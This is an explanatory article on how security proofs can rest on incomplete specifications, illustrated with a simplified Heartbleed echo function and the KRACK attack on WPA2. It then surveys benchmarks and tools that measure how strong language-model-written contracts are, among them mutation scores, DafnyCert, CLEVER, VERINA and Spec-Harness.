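# AI for finding gaps in security specifications and generating security proofs

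## What a security proof says and how it can be incomplete

Formal verification means proving that a program behaves as a written description requires, with a computer checking every step of the proof. The proof covers every input the description allows, not only those chosen for a test. In a security proof, the description specifies what an attacker must not be able to make the program do or reveal by sending it any message, however malformed. Until recently people wrote such proofs by hand, at great expense, and only a few programs have them. By the autumn of 2026 companies were trying to hand the work to AI. Cade Metz of The New York Times reported that startups such as &Truth and Axiom, and labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI, hope to verify the world's software with systems that write proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

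A correct security proof can still leave users exposed if the description it relies on omits something an attacker can use. A small function can show how this happens.

### A function, its contract and its invariant

Suppose a server lets clients check that a connection is still alive. The client sends a few bytes along with their claimed length, and the server sends the bytes back. The server stores incoming requests in one block of memory, the pool, which it allocates at start-up and reuses for all users. Each new request overwrites the beginning of the pool, leaving older data further along in place until a longer request overwrites it. Let *m* be the number of bytes that arrived and *n* the number the client claimed.

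A specification is a precise statement, in a logical language, of what a program must and must not do. For a single function it usually takes the form of a contract. The precondition is what must hold when other code calls the function, and the postcondition is what the function promises when it returns. Logicians write the two around the code as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}: if P holds before C runs, Q holds afterwards. Here is a correct echo function with its contract, where pool[0..m] means the first *m* bytes of the pool:

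```
Echo(pool, m, n)           precondition:  m ≤ length(pool)
    out := empty;  i := 0
    while i < m            invariant:     i ≤ m and out = pool[0..i]
        append pool[i] to out
        i := i + 1
    return out             postcondition: out = pool[0..m]
```

The line beside the loop is an invariant, a condition that must stay true throughout a loop, a data structure's life or a system's operation. The proof depends on it. Before the first pass, *i* is 0 and the output is empty, so the condition holds. Each pass appends byte number *i* and raises *i* by one, so the condition still holds. When the loop stops, *i* equals *m*, so the invariant is now the postcondition, and the correct function has reached it without using *n*.

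People check such arguments with two kinds of tool. In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the author writes out the proof and the program checks each step. A small core, the kernel, makes the final check, so a mistake by the author or in the rest of the proof assistant cannot turn a false statement into a theorem. An SMT-based verifier, such as Verus or Dafny, instead translates code and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) problems. Dafny uses the solver Z3 and, according to its developers, users must still supply hints, such as loop invariants, when the solver gets stuck. This automation requires more trust, because the whole of a large solver has to be correct, whereas a proof assistant relies only on its small kernel.

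That solver belongs to the trusted base, which is everything a proof assumes without proving. For the echo function, the trusted base also includes the compiler, the hardware and the claim that *m* is the number of bytes received. The list is longer for seL4, an operating-system kernel that a team in Australia verified with Isabelle in 2009. This kind of kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume that about 340 lines of handwritten ARM assembly, about 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware all work correctly. The project considers these far more likely to cause trouble than an error in Isabelle.

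We also have to trust that the specification fits its purpose. Gerwin Klein (2009), reporting for the seL4 team, granted the cynic's point that such a proof only shows that "the implementation has precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". He answered that the specification is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people can reason about it more easily. That is a good reason to expect fewer errors in it, but it helps little with omissions.

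### Three specifications and a leak

The echo function could have any of these specifications:

- Memory safety: for every position *i* that Echo reads, 0 ≤ *i* < length(pool).
- Functional correctness: out = pool[0..m], meaning that the output equals the bytes the client really sent.
- Confidentiality: for any two pools *p* and *q* of equal length with *p*[0..m] = *q*[0..m], Echo(*p*, *m*, *n*) = Echo(*q*, *m*, *n*). If the client's own bytes are the same, the reply is the same, whatever other users have left in the pool.

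Now take a programmer who worries about reading past the end of memory and writes this:

```
Echo(pool, m, n)
    if n > length(pool): return empty
    return pool[0..n]
```

Memory safety is easy to prove here. Either the function returns before reading anything, or it reads only positions below *n*, all of which lie inside the pool. But suppose the pool holds 64 bytes and Alice's last message was "my PIN is 4921", 14 characters long. Bob then sends the four bytes "bird" and claims to have sent 14. Bob's bytes overwrite the first four of Alice's, and the reply is "birdIN is 4921".

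Every read stayed within the allocated memory, so the theorem is still true. Functional correctness fails because the output should have been four bytes long. Confidentiality also fails, because if Alice's PIN had been 7305, Bob would have received a different reply to the same request.

Functional correctness implies confidentiality in this case, because an output that must equal the client's own bytes cannot contain anyone else's. The converse is false, since a function that always returns nothing is memory-safe and confidential but useless. Functional correctness can also be too strict. A server that drops every request with an inflated claim leaks nothing, yet it violates out = pool[0..m], so the specification would need another case to allow it. Confidentiality is harder to specify, because it compares two runs of the program while an ordinary contract describes one.

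The example is a simplified Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* gives the missing check as 1 + 2 + payload + 16 ≤ record length, so the type byte, two-byte length field, claimed payload and padding must together fit in the record received. OpenSSL also kept its own store of freed buffers for reuse. Ted Unangst observed in *heartbleed vs malloc.conf* that, because of this, protections in the system's memory allocator didn't help and casual testing turned up web headers and form data from earlier requests. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, connects the flaw to a breach that affected an estimated 4.5 million hospital patients.

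Whether a proof of memory safety would have stopped the over-read depends on what counts as a piece of allocated memory. If OpenSSL's whole private memory pool counts as one block, Bob's request can read past its own buffer without breaking the rule. John Regehr, a computer scientist who writes about program analysis, acknowledged that OpenSSL's private allocator could hide the over-read from an analysis tool. He proposed marking the allocator's functions as allocators, so that the tool would treat each request's buffer as a separate block and Bob's request would break the rule.

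### Four ways a guarantee can be incomplete

A specification is incomplete if some insecure program also satisfies it. The faulty Echo can satisfy the specification for more than one reason, and even the correct version can leak.

A postcondition can sound like a description of an echo and still be too weak. Suppose it requires only that the reply match the client's message up to the length of the shorter one. If the client sends "bird", the reply "birdIN is 4921" meets this requirement, because the first four bytes match and the postcondition does not cover the rest. Ordinary testing can miss the same kind of gap. Wheeler points out that developers mostly write tests for correct input, and that code coverage tools cannot detect a missing check.

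A precondition can be too strong. Requiring *n* = *m*, so that the client is honest about the length, makes the faulty Echo provably correct, because it returns pool[0..n], which is now the same as pool[0..m]. Every proof tool will correctly accept this. The requirement is harmless inside a verified program, where any caller must prove it first, but no caller can prove what a stranger will send over a network. The seL4 team avoided this problem by letting user programs do anything in their model, so the proof covers behaviour that is, in Klein's words, "benign, buggy, or malicious". Some conditions still apply to systems built on the kernel. According to the seL4 project, its integrity guarantee requires that isolated components have no write access to each other, and its confidentiality guarantee applies between the scheduler's security domains, not between arbitrary threads.

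A specification can also omit a security property entirely. For example, a version of Echo could return the right bytes but also copy each message into a log that every user can open. It would still satisfy all three specifications above, which cover only what the function reads and returns. Specifications also often omit timing. The seL4 confidentiality proof covers leaks through the kernel's stored data, but not leaks to an attacker who measures how long operations take.

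The last way a proof can be incomplete is by relying on a wrong assumption about the environment. For example, the correct Echo, with all three properties proved, might run on a server where two threads share the pool. If Bob's message arrives and Alice's overwrites it, Echo then returns pool[0..m] as its contract requires, but the bytes are Alice's. The proof depends on the assumption that nothing else writes to the pool during the call. Similarly, seL4's proofs hold only if devices that write to memory directly, without going through the processor, are absent or behave well, so the project wants their drivers verified too.

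### KRACK: a proof that still held

The same problem occurred in WPA2, the protocol that has protected most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, it and the access point agree on a fresh session key through a four-message handshake. In 2005, *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, by He, Sundararajan and colleagues, gave a formal proof of the handshake and stated that the proof held for a variety of failure-recovery strategies. Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* described KRACK, an attack he found with Frank Piessens that let an eavesdropper read traffic on protected networks.

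The handshake starts when the access point sends a random number. The device answers with one of its own, and both sides derive the session key from the two numbers and a secret they already share. In message 3, the access point sends another key for broadcast traffic. The device confirms with message 4 and installs the session key, meaning it starts encrypting with that key. Every packet after that carries a packet number, which starts from a fixed value when the device installs the key and rises by one with each packet.

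The packet number must never repeat under the same key, because the two together determine the keystream, the string of bits that masks the packet. If two messages p₁ and p₂ share a keystream k, an attacker sees c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k, where ⊕ is bitwise addition without carrying. Combining them cancels the keystream and gives c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂, so anyone who knows or can guess one message can read the other.

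Radio messages can get lost, so the access point resends message 3 if it doesn't receive message 4, and the standard requires the device to accept the repeat. The device then installs the same key again and resets the packet number to its starting value. An attacker positioned between the device and the access point can trigger this by blocking message 4. Windows and Apple's iOS were not vulnerable to this form of the attack because they violated the standard by ignoring the repeated message, but a related attack on the broadcast key still worked against them.

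None of this contradicted the earlier proof, because the session key stayed secret and the attacker could not impersonate either side. Vanhoef explains that the proofs did not model when a device should install the key. The standard's original text had the same gap, since its pseudo-code covered how to process certain handshake messages but not when to process them.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, found three simplifications in the 2005 proof by He and colleagues, any one of which would have hidden the attack. The proof did not explicitly consider the properties of the encryption layer, so reuse of a packet number could not appear as a failure. It modelled just one of the protocol's counters and assumed that this counter only goes up, which is untrue of devices that follow the standard. It also treated each handshake as a fixed sequence of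 steps, without the branches that lead to a reset. The first simplification left a needed property unstated, and the other two were wrong assumptions about how real devices behave.

Cremers and colleagues then built a more detailed model in Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols. Without the patches, the model exhibits the KRACK attacks. With two countermeasures, mainly a rule that a device must not reset the packet number of a key already in use, they proved that the keys stay secret and that both sides authenticate each other. The analysis took around 70 lemmas (intermediate theorems) and about two hours of computing on an eight-core machine. They note that the model excludes side channels and mistakes in individual implementations, and that they neither proved nor disproved that an attacker can make a patched device reinstall a broadcast key.

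### Why proofs stayed rare

Until recently, proving more about a system took years of expert labour. The seL4 kernel is the usual point of comparison. According to Klein, designing and writing its 8,700 lines of C took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, of which about 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. The proof came to 165,000 lines, or 200,000 with libraries and generated material. *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, reports that the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines, and that the proof files had grown to around 500,000 lines by 2015 as the team added features and further properties.

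Much of the proof effort went into invariants. The team proved more than 150 of them, from simple ones (no two kernel objects overlap in memory) to intricate relations between access rights and the state of threads. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the longer of the proof's two stages. They also make changes more laborious, because every operation has to preserve all of them. One new system call that bundled existing ones took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. Interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several months to add, then another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

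Verifying seL4 uncovered 144 defects in its C code, in addition to the 16 that testing and student projects had found before verification began in earnest. Klein expected a second kernel of this kind to need only 8 person-years, about twice the estimated effort of building one conventionally, and argued that this compared well with the cost of high-grade security certification. (The team gives that cost as $10,000 a line in the paper but $1,000 on the website.) But twice the effort is a lot for software that already seems to work, and few developers had the skills. seL4 was not unusual in needing so much proof. In CompCert, a verified C compiler, the proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler.

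Writing seL4's top-level specification took about four person-months, while the proof took 20 person-years. Language models have begun to reduce the work of proving. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a system built around a fine-tuned model proved up to 77.6% of a benchmark of seL4 theorems. Such a system starts from a statement to prove, and, as Metz notes, someone must first specify how the software should behave.

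## Measuring whether a specification is strong enough

A verifier gives little help in judging a specification because it checks only that the code and contract agree. Any program that finishes without an error satisfies the postcondition "true", which allows every output. Such empty contracts are common. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gathered 14,936 attempts at contracts for Java methods that the verifier OpenJML had accepted, nearly all of them written by language models. Of these, 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition. In 1,888 cases, the output was just the original program with no contract.

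Experts also miss weak specifications. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. The code carried out each request exactly once, but the specification did not require this. Other researchers disabled the check for duplicate requests with a small patch, and the faulty version still verified. In a payment system, a change like that could charge a customer twice.

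### Four possible errors

Suppose the programmer's intention were written as formulas. Let P(x) hold for the inputs x that the function should accept, and let R(x, y) hold when y is an acceptable output for x. The contract has a precondition pre(x) and a postcondition post(x, y), which may differ from P and R in four ways. The table illustrates each with the echo function (∃ means "there is", ∧ "and", ¬ "not").

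| Error | Formula | Example from Echo |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition excludes a valid call | ∃x: P(x) ∧ ¬pre(x) | Requiring *n* = *m* |
| The precondition admits an invalid call | ∃x: pre(x) ∧ ¬P(x) | Leaving out *m* ≤ length(pool) |
| The postcondition rejects valid behaviour | ∃x, y: P(x) ∧ R(x, y) ∧ ¬post(x, y) | Requiring out = pool[0..m] where dropping a dishonest request is also acceptable |
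| The postcondition admits invalid behaviour | ∃x, y: P(x) ∧ post(x, y) ∧ ¬R(x, y) | Requiring the reply to match only up to the length of the shorter message |

A precondition that is too strong or a postcondition that is too weak never causes a proof to fail. By the rule of consequence in Hoare logic, a true triple {P} C {Q} stays true if P becomes stronger or Q becomes weaker. Code that meets the intended contract therefore also meets one that excludes valid calls or admits invalid behaviour. The opposite errors tend to show up during the proof, because the code must then handle inputs nobody designed it for, or meet a demand that correct code need not meet.

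In practice, P and R don't exist as formulas. If they did, the author could use them as the specification. People have an English description, some tests and perhaps a working program, and the English leaves cases open. For example, a task description that asks for dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy may leave unclear whether a single-digit month is valid. So every way of measuring strength uses a substitute for P and R.

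### Killing mutants

One substitute is the program itself. If the code is correct, a good contract should accept it and reject mutants, which are copies with a deliberate fault. Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) used this idea in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* to build FormalBench, a benchmark of 700 Java methods. A tool called Major makes the mutants, each with one small fault, and OpenJML tries to verify each mutant against the contract. If verification fails, the contract "kills" the mutant. The completeness rate is the fraction of mutants killed.

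Le-Cong and colleagues decided against comparing each contract with a human-written one because they thought it would take too much labour and that the difference between two specifications is hard to quantify. They checked their score against human judgement on 20 contracts. The eight that annotators called complete averaged 0.91, and the twelve they called incomplete averaged 0.77.

Misu and colleagues show what such a score leaves out. Their example is changeCase, a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this contract for it, given here in simplified notation:

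```
requires  'A' ≤ c ≤ 'z'
ensures   if 'a' ≤ c ≤ 'z' then 'A' ≤ result ≤ 'Z'
```

OpenJML accepts the specification, but a method that returned "Q" for every character would also satisfy it. The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, and it doesn't restrict the result for other characters. The precondition is too strict, because it excludes characters such as "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly.

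Major produced 33 mutants of changeCase. The contract above scored 0.36, the empty contract 0.09, and a contract with an exact postcondition for every branch 0.94. The scores rank the contracts correctly, but an author who sees 0.36 learns only that something is missing. A single number can't show that the contract needs both a looser precondition and a tighter postcondition. Deleting the precondition fixes one of these faults but raises the score only to 0.39. Even that gain comes from one mutant for which OpenJML could not prove a range check in the altered code. The same problem explains why the empty contract scores above zero.

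Someone writing a contract also can't tell from the score when to stop strengthening it. Two of the 33 mutants behave exactly like the original, so no correct contract can kill them, and the highest possible score is 0.94 (31 of 33). A contract with a false postcondition doesn't verify and gets no score, which can make averages misleading. In FormalBench's results, the model CodeLlama-34B has a completeness rate of 100%, but only 0.1% of its contracts verified, or about one program.

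Misu and colleagues examined how mutants were killed for 55 contracts. Only 27% of the kills came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant, while 32% were timeouts and 40% were other verification failures in the mutated code. The mutation score still tracked human ratings of these contracts' completeness better than the researchers' own measure did (a correlation of 0.72 against 0.45). The score is useful for ranking contracts but much less useful for repairing them.

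### Proving that a contract is weak or strong

Silva and colleagues replace the score with a proof of whether the contract allows only one output for each allowed input. For an allowed input *x*, let A(x) = {y : post(x, y)} be the set of outputs the contract allows. The contract is strong if A(x) has exactly one member for every allowed input, and weak if it has more than one for some allowed input.

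The tool DafnyCert first tries to prove that a contract is strong enough. It writes a small method that calls the original twice on the same input, and asks Dafny to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny reasons about a call using only the method's contract, not its code, so the proof can succeed only if the contract allows just one result for each input. If the proof fails, the tool looks for a mutant that still satisfies the contract and an input on which the mutant and the original return different results. The proof, or the mutant and input, serves as a certificate that anyone can recheck with Dafny without trusting DafnyCert. *SpecAgent* (2026), a system that writes specifications, includes a similar check on return values that needs neither tests nor mutants.

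Silva and colleagues give the example of a method that computes how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0, so a mutant that always returns 0 satisfies it. DafnyCert found this mutant and a ladder for which the correct answer is 462. The benchmark had labelled the contract strong. Across 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, 16.3% of the labels were wrong by their definition. In the benchmark that people had labelled by hand, 19 of the 20 wrong labels were on weak contracts labelled strong.

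This definition doesn't cover all four errors. A contract counts as strong if it allows only one output for each call it permits, even if that output is wrong or the contract excludes most valid calls. A correct contract can also count as weak because it is deliberately loose, such as one that lets a search return any position of a repeated value. The method also requires deterministic code, which rules out randomised algorithms such as key generation.

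### Testing the contract instead of the code

Tests are another source of information about intent. An ordinary test runs the program, so it does not show whether the contract is strong enough. In Dafny, a test can call a method and assert the expected result, and the verifier then tries to prove the assertion from the contract alone. If the contract is too weak, the proof fails even when the code is right.

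Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, give the example of a linear search, which should return a position of the value *x* in an array, or −1 if *x* is absent. In one attempt, a language model wrote two clauses:

- If the result is −1, *x* is nowhere in the array.
- If the result is 0 or more, it is a valid position and *x* is there.

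The code verifies against both clauses, but the contract also permits −5 for any array. A test that searches for 2 in [3, 2, 1, 3] and asserts that the result is 1 therefore fails, which exposes the gap. A third clause, requiring the result to be at least −1 and less than the array's length, closes the gap.

In another attempt, the model added a fourth clause requiring that *x* not occur earlier in the array. This also verifies because the code happens to return the first match, but the description allows any match. Ordinary assertions still pass, so Faria and colleagues add assertions that should fail. For example, they assert that searching for 3 returns position 0, even though position 3 would also be correct. If Dafny can prove such an assertion, the contract is too strong.

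Faria and colleagues tested the approach on 110 short Dafny programs, stripped of every annotation except the test assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had to supply the contracts, invariants and proof hints, and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. Together they solved 98.2% of the programs within eight attempts, and needed two on average. The researchers then examined 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. In seven, the code had verified against its contract, but the tests failed because the postcondition was weak or missing. Without the test assertions, those seven would have counted as successes.

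In a manual comparison, 106 of the 110 final contracts were logically equivalent to expert-written ones. Of the other four, three had a precondition that was too weak and one had a postcondition that was too strong. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four after receiving feedback from assertions that should fail. The results are encouraging, but the programs average about 23 lines, and the models could read the tests while writing the contracts.

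### Comparing with a reference specification

A proof can compare a specification with an expert's specification for the same task on every input. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this in Lean for 161 programming problems. A model reads an English description, writes a specification, and must prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. It must then write a program and prove that the program satisfies the hidden specification. Each hidden specification took about 25 minutes to write on average, plus 15 minutes of review by a colleague. When the benchmark appeared, the best systems completed all the steps for one of the 161 problems.

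Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, compare the two specifications in smaller steps. Their benchmark has 189 Lean problems, and its evaluator checks separately for each of the four errors, with the reference standing in for P and R. One problem is to remove the element at position *k* from an array, so the reference precondition is k < size. If a model writes k < size − 1, the evaluator finds a valid call that this excludes, position 4 in an array of five. If it writes k < size + 1, position 5 shows that the precondition admits an invalid call. (The terminology can be confusing. A postcondition that admits no invalid behaviour is "sound" in VERINA and "complete" in Spec-Harness.)

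The evaluator first asks a language model for a proof. If that fails, it falls back on the benchmark's test cases and on random inputs, so it may return only that the property might hold or that the result is unknown. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, note that the proof attempt rarely settles whether the property holds, so most verdicts rest on tests. CLEVER accepts only a proof, so its results depend heavily on whether the reference specification is correct.

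Sosso and colleagues examined those references with three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They found arguable errors in 80 of the 161, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. In 48 cases the cause was a slip in Lean, such as missing parentheses or "and" in place of "implies". Others misstated the task. A reference for an encryption exercise shifted the letters the wrong way, which described decryption. The human-written reference for a task about swapping upper and lower case had the same mistake the language model made with changeCase. It required each output letter to have the right case but not to be the right letter.

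Proving programs correct did not reveal most of these errors. The Claude-based agent proved an implementation correct against 34 of the flawed entries. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 entries where the error weakened the specification, compared with 21 of the other 64. The classification of errors is rough, but the rule of consequence predicts this difference.

Another thirteen references were sound but reflected only one of the reasonable readings of the English. In some, the reference accepted the output in any order, while the model required the original order. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write out all the acceptable readings of 105 problems. This produced 290 candidates, of which only 15 matched the reference. Over all its runs, Claude wrote a defensible specification for 159 of the 161 problems but could prove equivalence for only 67.

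An equivalence proof is also useless if no program can satisfy either specification. CLEVER's theorem requires only that the same programs satisfy both specifications on all inputs, so it is true when none do. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that satisfies each of them.

### Four scores instead of one

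Spec-Harness needs no reference specification. It takes a working implementation as its guide to what the code should do, as mutation scores do, but it leaves the code alone and alters the outputs. It first generates inputs and runs the implementation on them. An input on which the method returns normally is valid, and the result is the correct output. An input that makes the method fail is invalid. For each correct output it then makes up to five wrong ones, for example by adding 1 to a number. The four scores correspond to the four errors:

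| Score | Tested on | What OpenJML must prove | A low score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreCorr | Valid input *i* | pre(i) | Precondition excludes valid calls |
| PreComp | Invalid input *i′* | ¬pre(i′) | Precondition admits invalid calls |
| PostCorr | Valid input *i*, correct output *o* | pre(i) ⇒ post(i, o) | Postcondition rejects valid behaviour |
| PostComp | Valid input *i*, wrong output *o′* | pre(i) ∧ ¬post(i, o′) | Postcondition admits invalid behaviour |

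For each test case, Spec-Harness replaces the method's body with a stub that fixes the input and output, then uses OpenJML to try to prove either the statement or its negation. Each score is the share of test cases for which OpenJML proves the statement. Cases where it can prove neither within 300 seconds are left out, so a slow solver cannot lower the score.

The scores for changeCase indicate the two repairs its contract needs. The contract accepts "B" as the output for "b", but it also accepts "C", so PostCorr is high and PostComp is low. Testing "+" lowers PreCorr because the precondition rejects a character the method handles. PreComp does not apply because no character makes the method fail.

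In their main experiment, Misu and colleagues scored 14,934 of the contracts that OpenJML had accepted, using five valid inputs for each method. They gave zero to any contract that had no postcondition or came with altered code. Only 35.6% of the contracts scored at least 0.75 on both PostCorr and PostComp. Another 18.9% were true but weak, with a perfect PostCorr and a PostComp below 0.25.

Houdini, an older program that fills in templates and deletes whatever the verifier refutes, had the highest acceptance rate but did worst. In one of the two benchmarks, it got contracts accepted for 94% of the methods, but only 2% of the methods had a contract that passed both thresholds. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted contracts with a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input, so the contract never applied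 and would be true of any code.

Two doctoral students rated 100 accepted contracts without seeing the scores, and the combined threshold matched their judgement on 67 of them. Most disagreements involved preconditions that reject valid inputs, which the threshold doesn't measure directly.

Misu and colleagues also gave coding agents the four scores as feedback while the agents wrote contracts, then tested the contracts on cases the agents had not seen. With OpenAI's Codex, the share of methods whose contract verified and passed both thresholds rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on the other. The share rose for all three agents on both benchmarks, though three of the six gains were not statistically significant. The stronger contracts were harder to prove, and Claude Code's share of contracts that verified fell from 86% to 74% on the first benchmark and from 68% to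 45% on the second.

### What mutants and tests miss

Mutants represent only the faults that a tool can generate. Typical rules alter a comparison, replace a return value or remove a call. None of them would make Echo also copy each message to a public log, so a contract could kill every mutant and still allow the log. Altered outputs have the same limit. Misu and colleagues acknowledge that Spec-Harness does not cover frame conditions, the clauses that restrict which data a method may change.

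The search can fail even for ordinary faults. DafnyCert's automatic search missed 268 of the 3,323 contracts that Silva and colleagues eventually showed to be weak. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) tried to get more varied faults by having a language model write some of the mutants, for 420 methods from real Python and Java projects, but they still describe the result as a proxy for completeness. They also discard any mutant that passes the project's own tests, to make sure it is really faulty. This filter can remove security faults. If a project's tests contain only honest requests, a mutant missing the length check whose absence caused Heartbleed would pass them all and be discarded.

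Tests have a similar weakness, because they check the contract only on the chosen inputs. The five inputs per method in Spec-Harness cover 98.7% of the branches in one benchmark, but, as Wheeler points out about coverage, a missing check has no branch to cover. A contract that just lists the observed results can also do well on tests. Daikon, an older tool that infers contracts from test runs, produced a contract for the absolute-value function under which, if the input is one of three observed numbers, the result is one of three observed outputs.

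The largest risk is that the reference program is wrong. Le-Cong and colleagues checked their 700 programs by hand, which is feasible for short methods but much harder for a library like OpenSSL. If the faulty Echo were the reference, its reply to Bob, "birdIN is 4921", would go into the test data as the correct output. The contract out = pool[0..m] would lose points for rejecting that reply, and a contract that required the leak would get full marks.

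## Writing specifications with language models

Someone gives a language model the faulty echo function, with no other information, and asks for a contract. The easiest answer restates the two branches of the code:

```
ensures   if n > length(pool) then out is empty
          else out = pool[0..n]
```

The code meets this contract, so a verifier accepts it. The contract also counts as strong by DafnyCert's definition, since it allows only one output for each input. But the contract requires the server to answer Bob's request with "birdIN is 4921". The model has specified the leak as intended behaviour, so a correct server, which would reply "bird", would fail verification.

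### What a model can work from

Code supplies the details a proof needs, such as variable names, memory accesses and loop structure, but it is a poor guide to intent because any bug in it looks like a design decision. A written requirement such as "return the bytes the client sent" would rule out leaking other data from memory, but it doesn't help with loop invariants or memory accesses.

Tests give exact examples of intended behaviour, but only for the inputs someone chose, and they can be wrong. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks for faulty tests before a coding agent starts on a task. One agent writes a specification from the task description and the existing code without seeing the tests, because a specification derived from bad tests would repeat their errors. Where the specification and the tests disagree, the system proves that any program meeting the specification must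 fail a test, but someone still has to decide whether the specification or the test is wrong.

Standards cover cases that a short requirement leaves out. RFC 6520, the internet standard for the heartbeat feature, requires the receiver to discard a message whose claimed length is too large, the case that the faulty Echo mishandles. But a standard can have gaps too. The original Wi-Fi standard had no rule about when to install a key, the omission behind KRACK, so a model that followed it faithfully would have had no such rule either.

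### Draft, check, verify, repair

Most systems that write specifications use the same loop:

1. The model drafts a contract, usually with loop invariants and other hints.
2. A parser and type checker reject drafts that are not well formed.
3. A verifier tries to prove that the code meets the contract.
4. If either check fails, the model receives the error message and revises the draft.

*SpecAgent*, which writes contracts for C, adds steps to plan and to critique the draft, and can go back to revise a specification that others depend on. Error messages helped even early models. In *Clover*, Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to write contracts and invariants for 60 textbook Dafny programs. It succeeded on 28 in one try, and on 41 with three tries and feedback from Dafny.

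*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that type checking finds errors of form but does not establish that a specification matches what the user wants. A successful proof doesn't establish that either.

Many specifications written by language models do not even compile. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave six models an English description and a working program for each of 164 short exercises, and asked for a specification in Rocq. A specification succeeded if it compiled, accepted every correct test result (about 756 per exercise) and accepted none of ten wrong ones taken from mutants. It accepted a result if a model could prove in Rocq that the specification held for that input and output. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 78% of its specifications compiling and 28% succeeding, while DeepSeek-V3.1 came last, with 8%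 compiling and 1.2% succeeding.

These scores understate how good the specifications were, because a failed proof may mean a weak prover rather than a bad specification. When Yang and colleagues ran their own human-written specifications through the same tests, the best prover could confirm only 50 of the 164 as accepting all the correct results. Gemini's total of 46 was therefore close to the most the method could register. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

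*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) examines a more demanding kind of verification. VeriFast checks C programs using separation logic, in which a contract also states which pieces of memory a function owns. The proofs need many hints. For example, a 16-line function that appends an item to a linked list needs 34 additional lines of specification.

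The researchers gave each of 303 functions from 60 C programs to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o in three forms, which produced 2,727 outputs. They compared each output by hand with the intended behaviour and ran VeriFast on it.

| What the model received with the code | Contract equivalent or stronger | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| English description | 83% | 24.6% |
| Formal contract | 97% | 29.5% |
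| Formal contract plus facts needed for the proof | 97% | 39.9% |
| All outputs | 92% | 31.4% |

English descriptions allowed weaker guarantees, and 114 of the 116 weakened contracts came from them. Counting a stronger contract as a success is generous, because its precondition may be too strong.

The source code's behaviour stayed the same in 91.0% of outputs. Most of the other 246 failed to compile, but 102 had small changes in meaning, such as an added or deleted "if". These are more worrying, because if such a version verifies, the proof is about a different program from the one the user supplied.

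Fan and colleagues also repaired a sample of failed outputs by hand. They attributed 94% of the errors, such as a missing instruction to unfold a definition, to poor knowledge of VeriFast and its logic, and few to faulty reasoning about the program. Errors from poor knowledge of the tool should become rarer as models improve, but a model with better knowledge can still write a specification that doesn't match what the user wanted.

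### When the code may be wrong

The VeriFast and Rocq experiments started from working programs, but in practice people verify code because they don't know whether it works. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this situation with 1,403 C programs people had written for 500 programming-contest problems. Of the programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, with extended reasoning off, wrote contracts in ACSL, a specification language for C. The tool Frama-C then tried to prove them.

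For the correct programs, contracts written from the code alone verified most often, in 22.7% of attempts. Adding the written requirement lowered the figure to 18.5%, and replacing the code with just the function's signature lowered it to 9.3%.

One problem shows why the requirement made proofs harder. The problem defines a rhombus of order 1 as a single cell, and a rhombus of order *n* as the previous one plus every cell that shares a side with it. The program computes the number of cells as 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied that formula into the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the count recursively, as r(1) = 1 and r(*n*) = r(*n* − 1) + 4(*n* − 1). This is closer to the problem's definition, but proving that it equals the formula requires induction, which Frama-C's solvers could not do automatically.

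The easy proof shows almost nothing about rhombuses. If the programmer had mistakenly written 2*n*(*n* + 1) + 1, which gives five cells for order 1, a postcondition copied from the code would have verified just as quickly.

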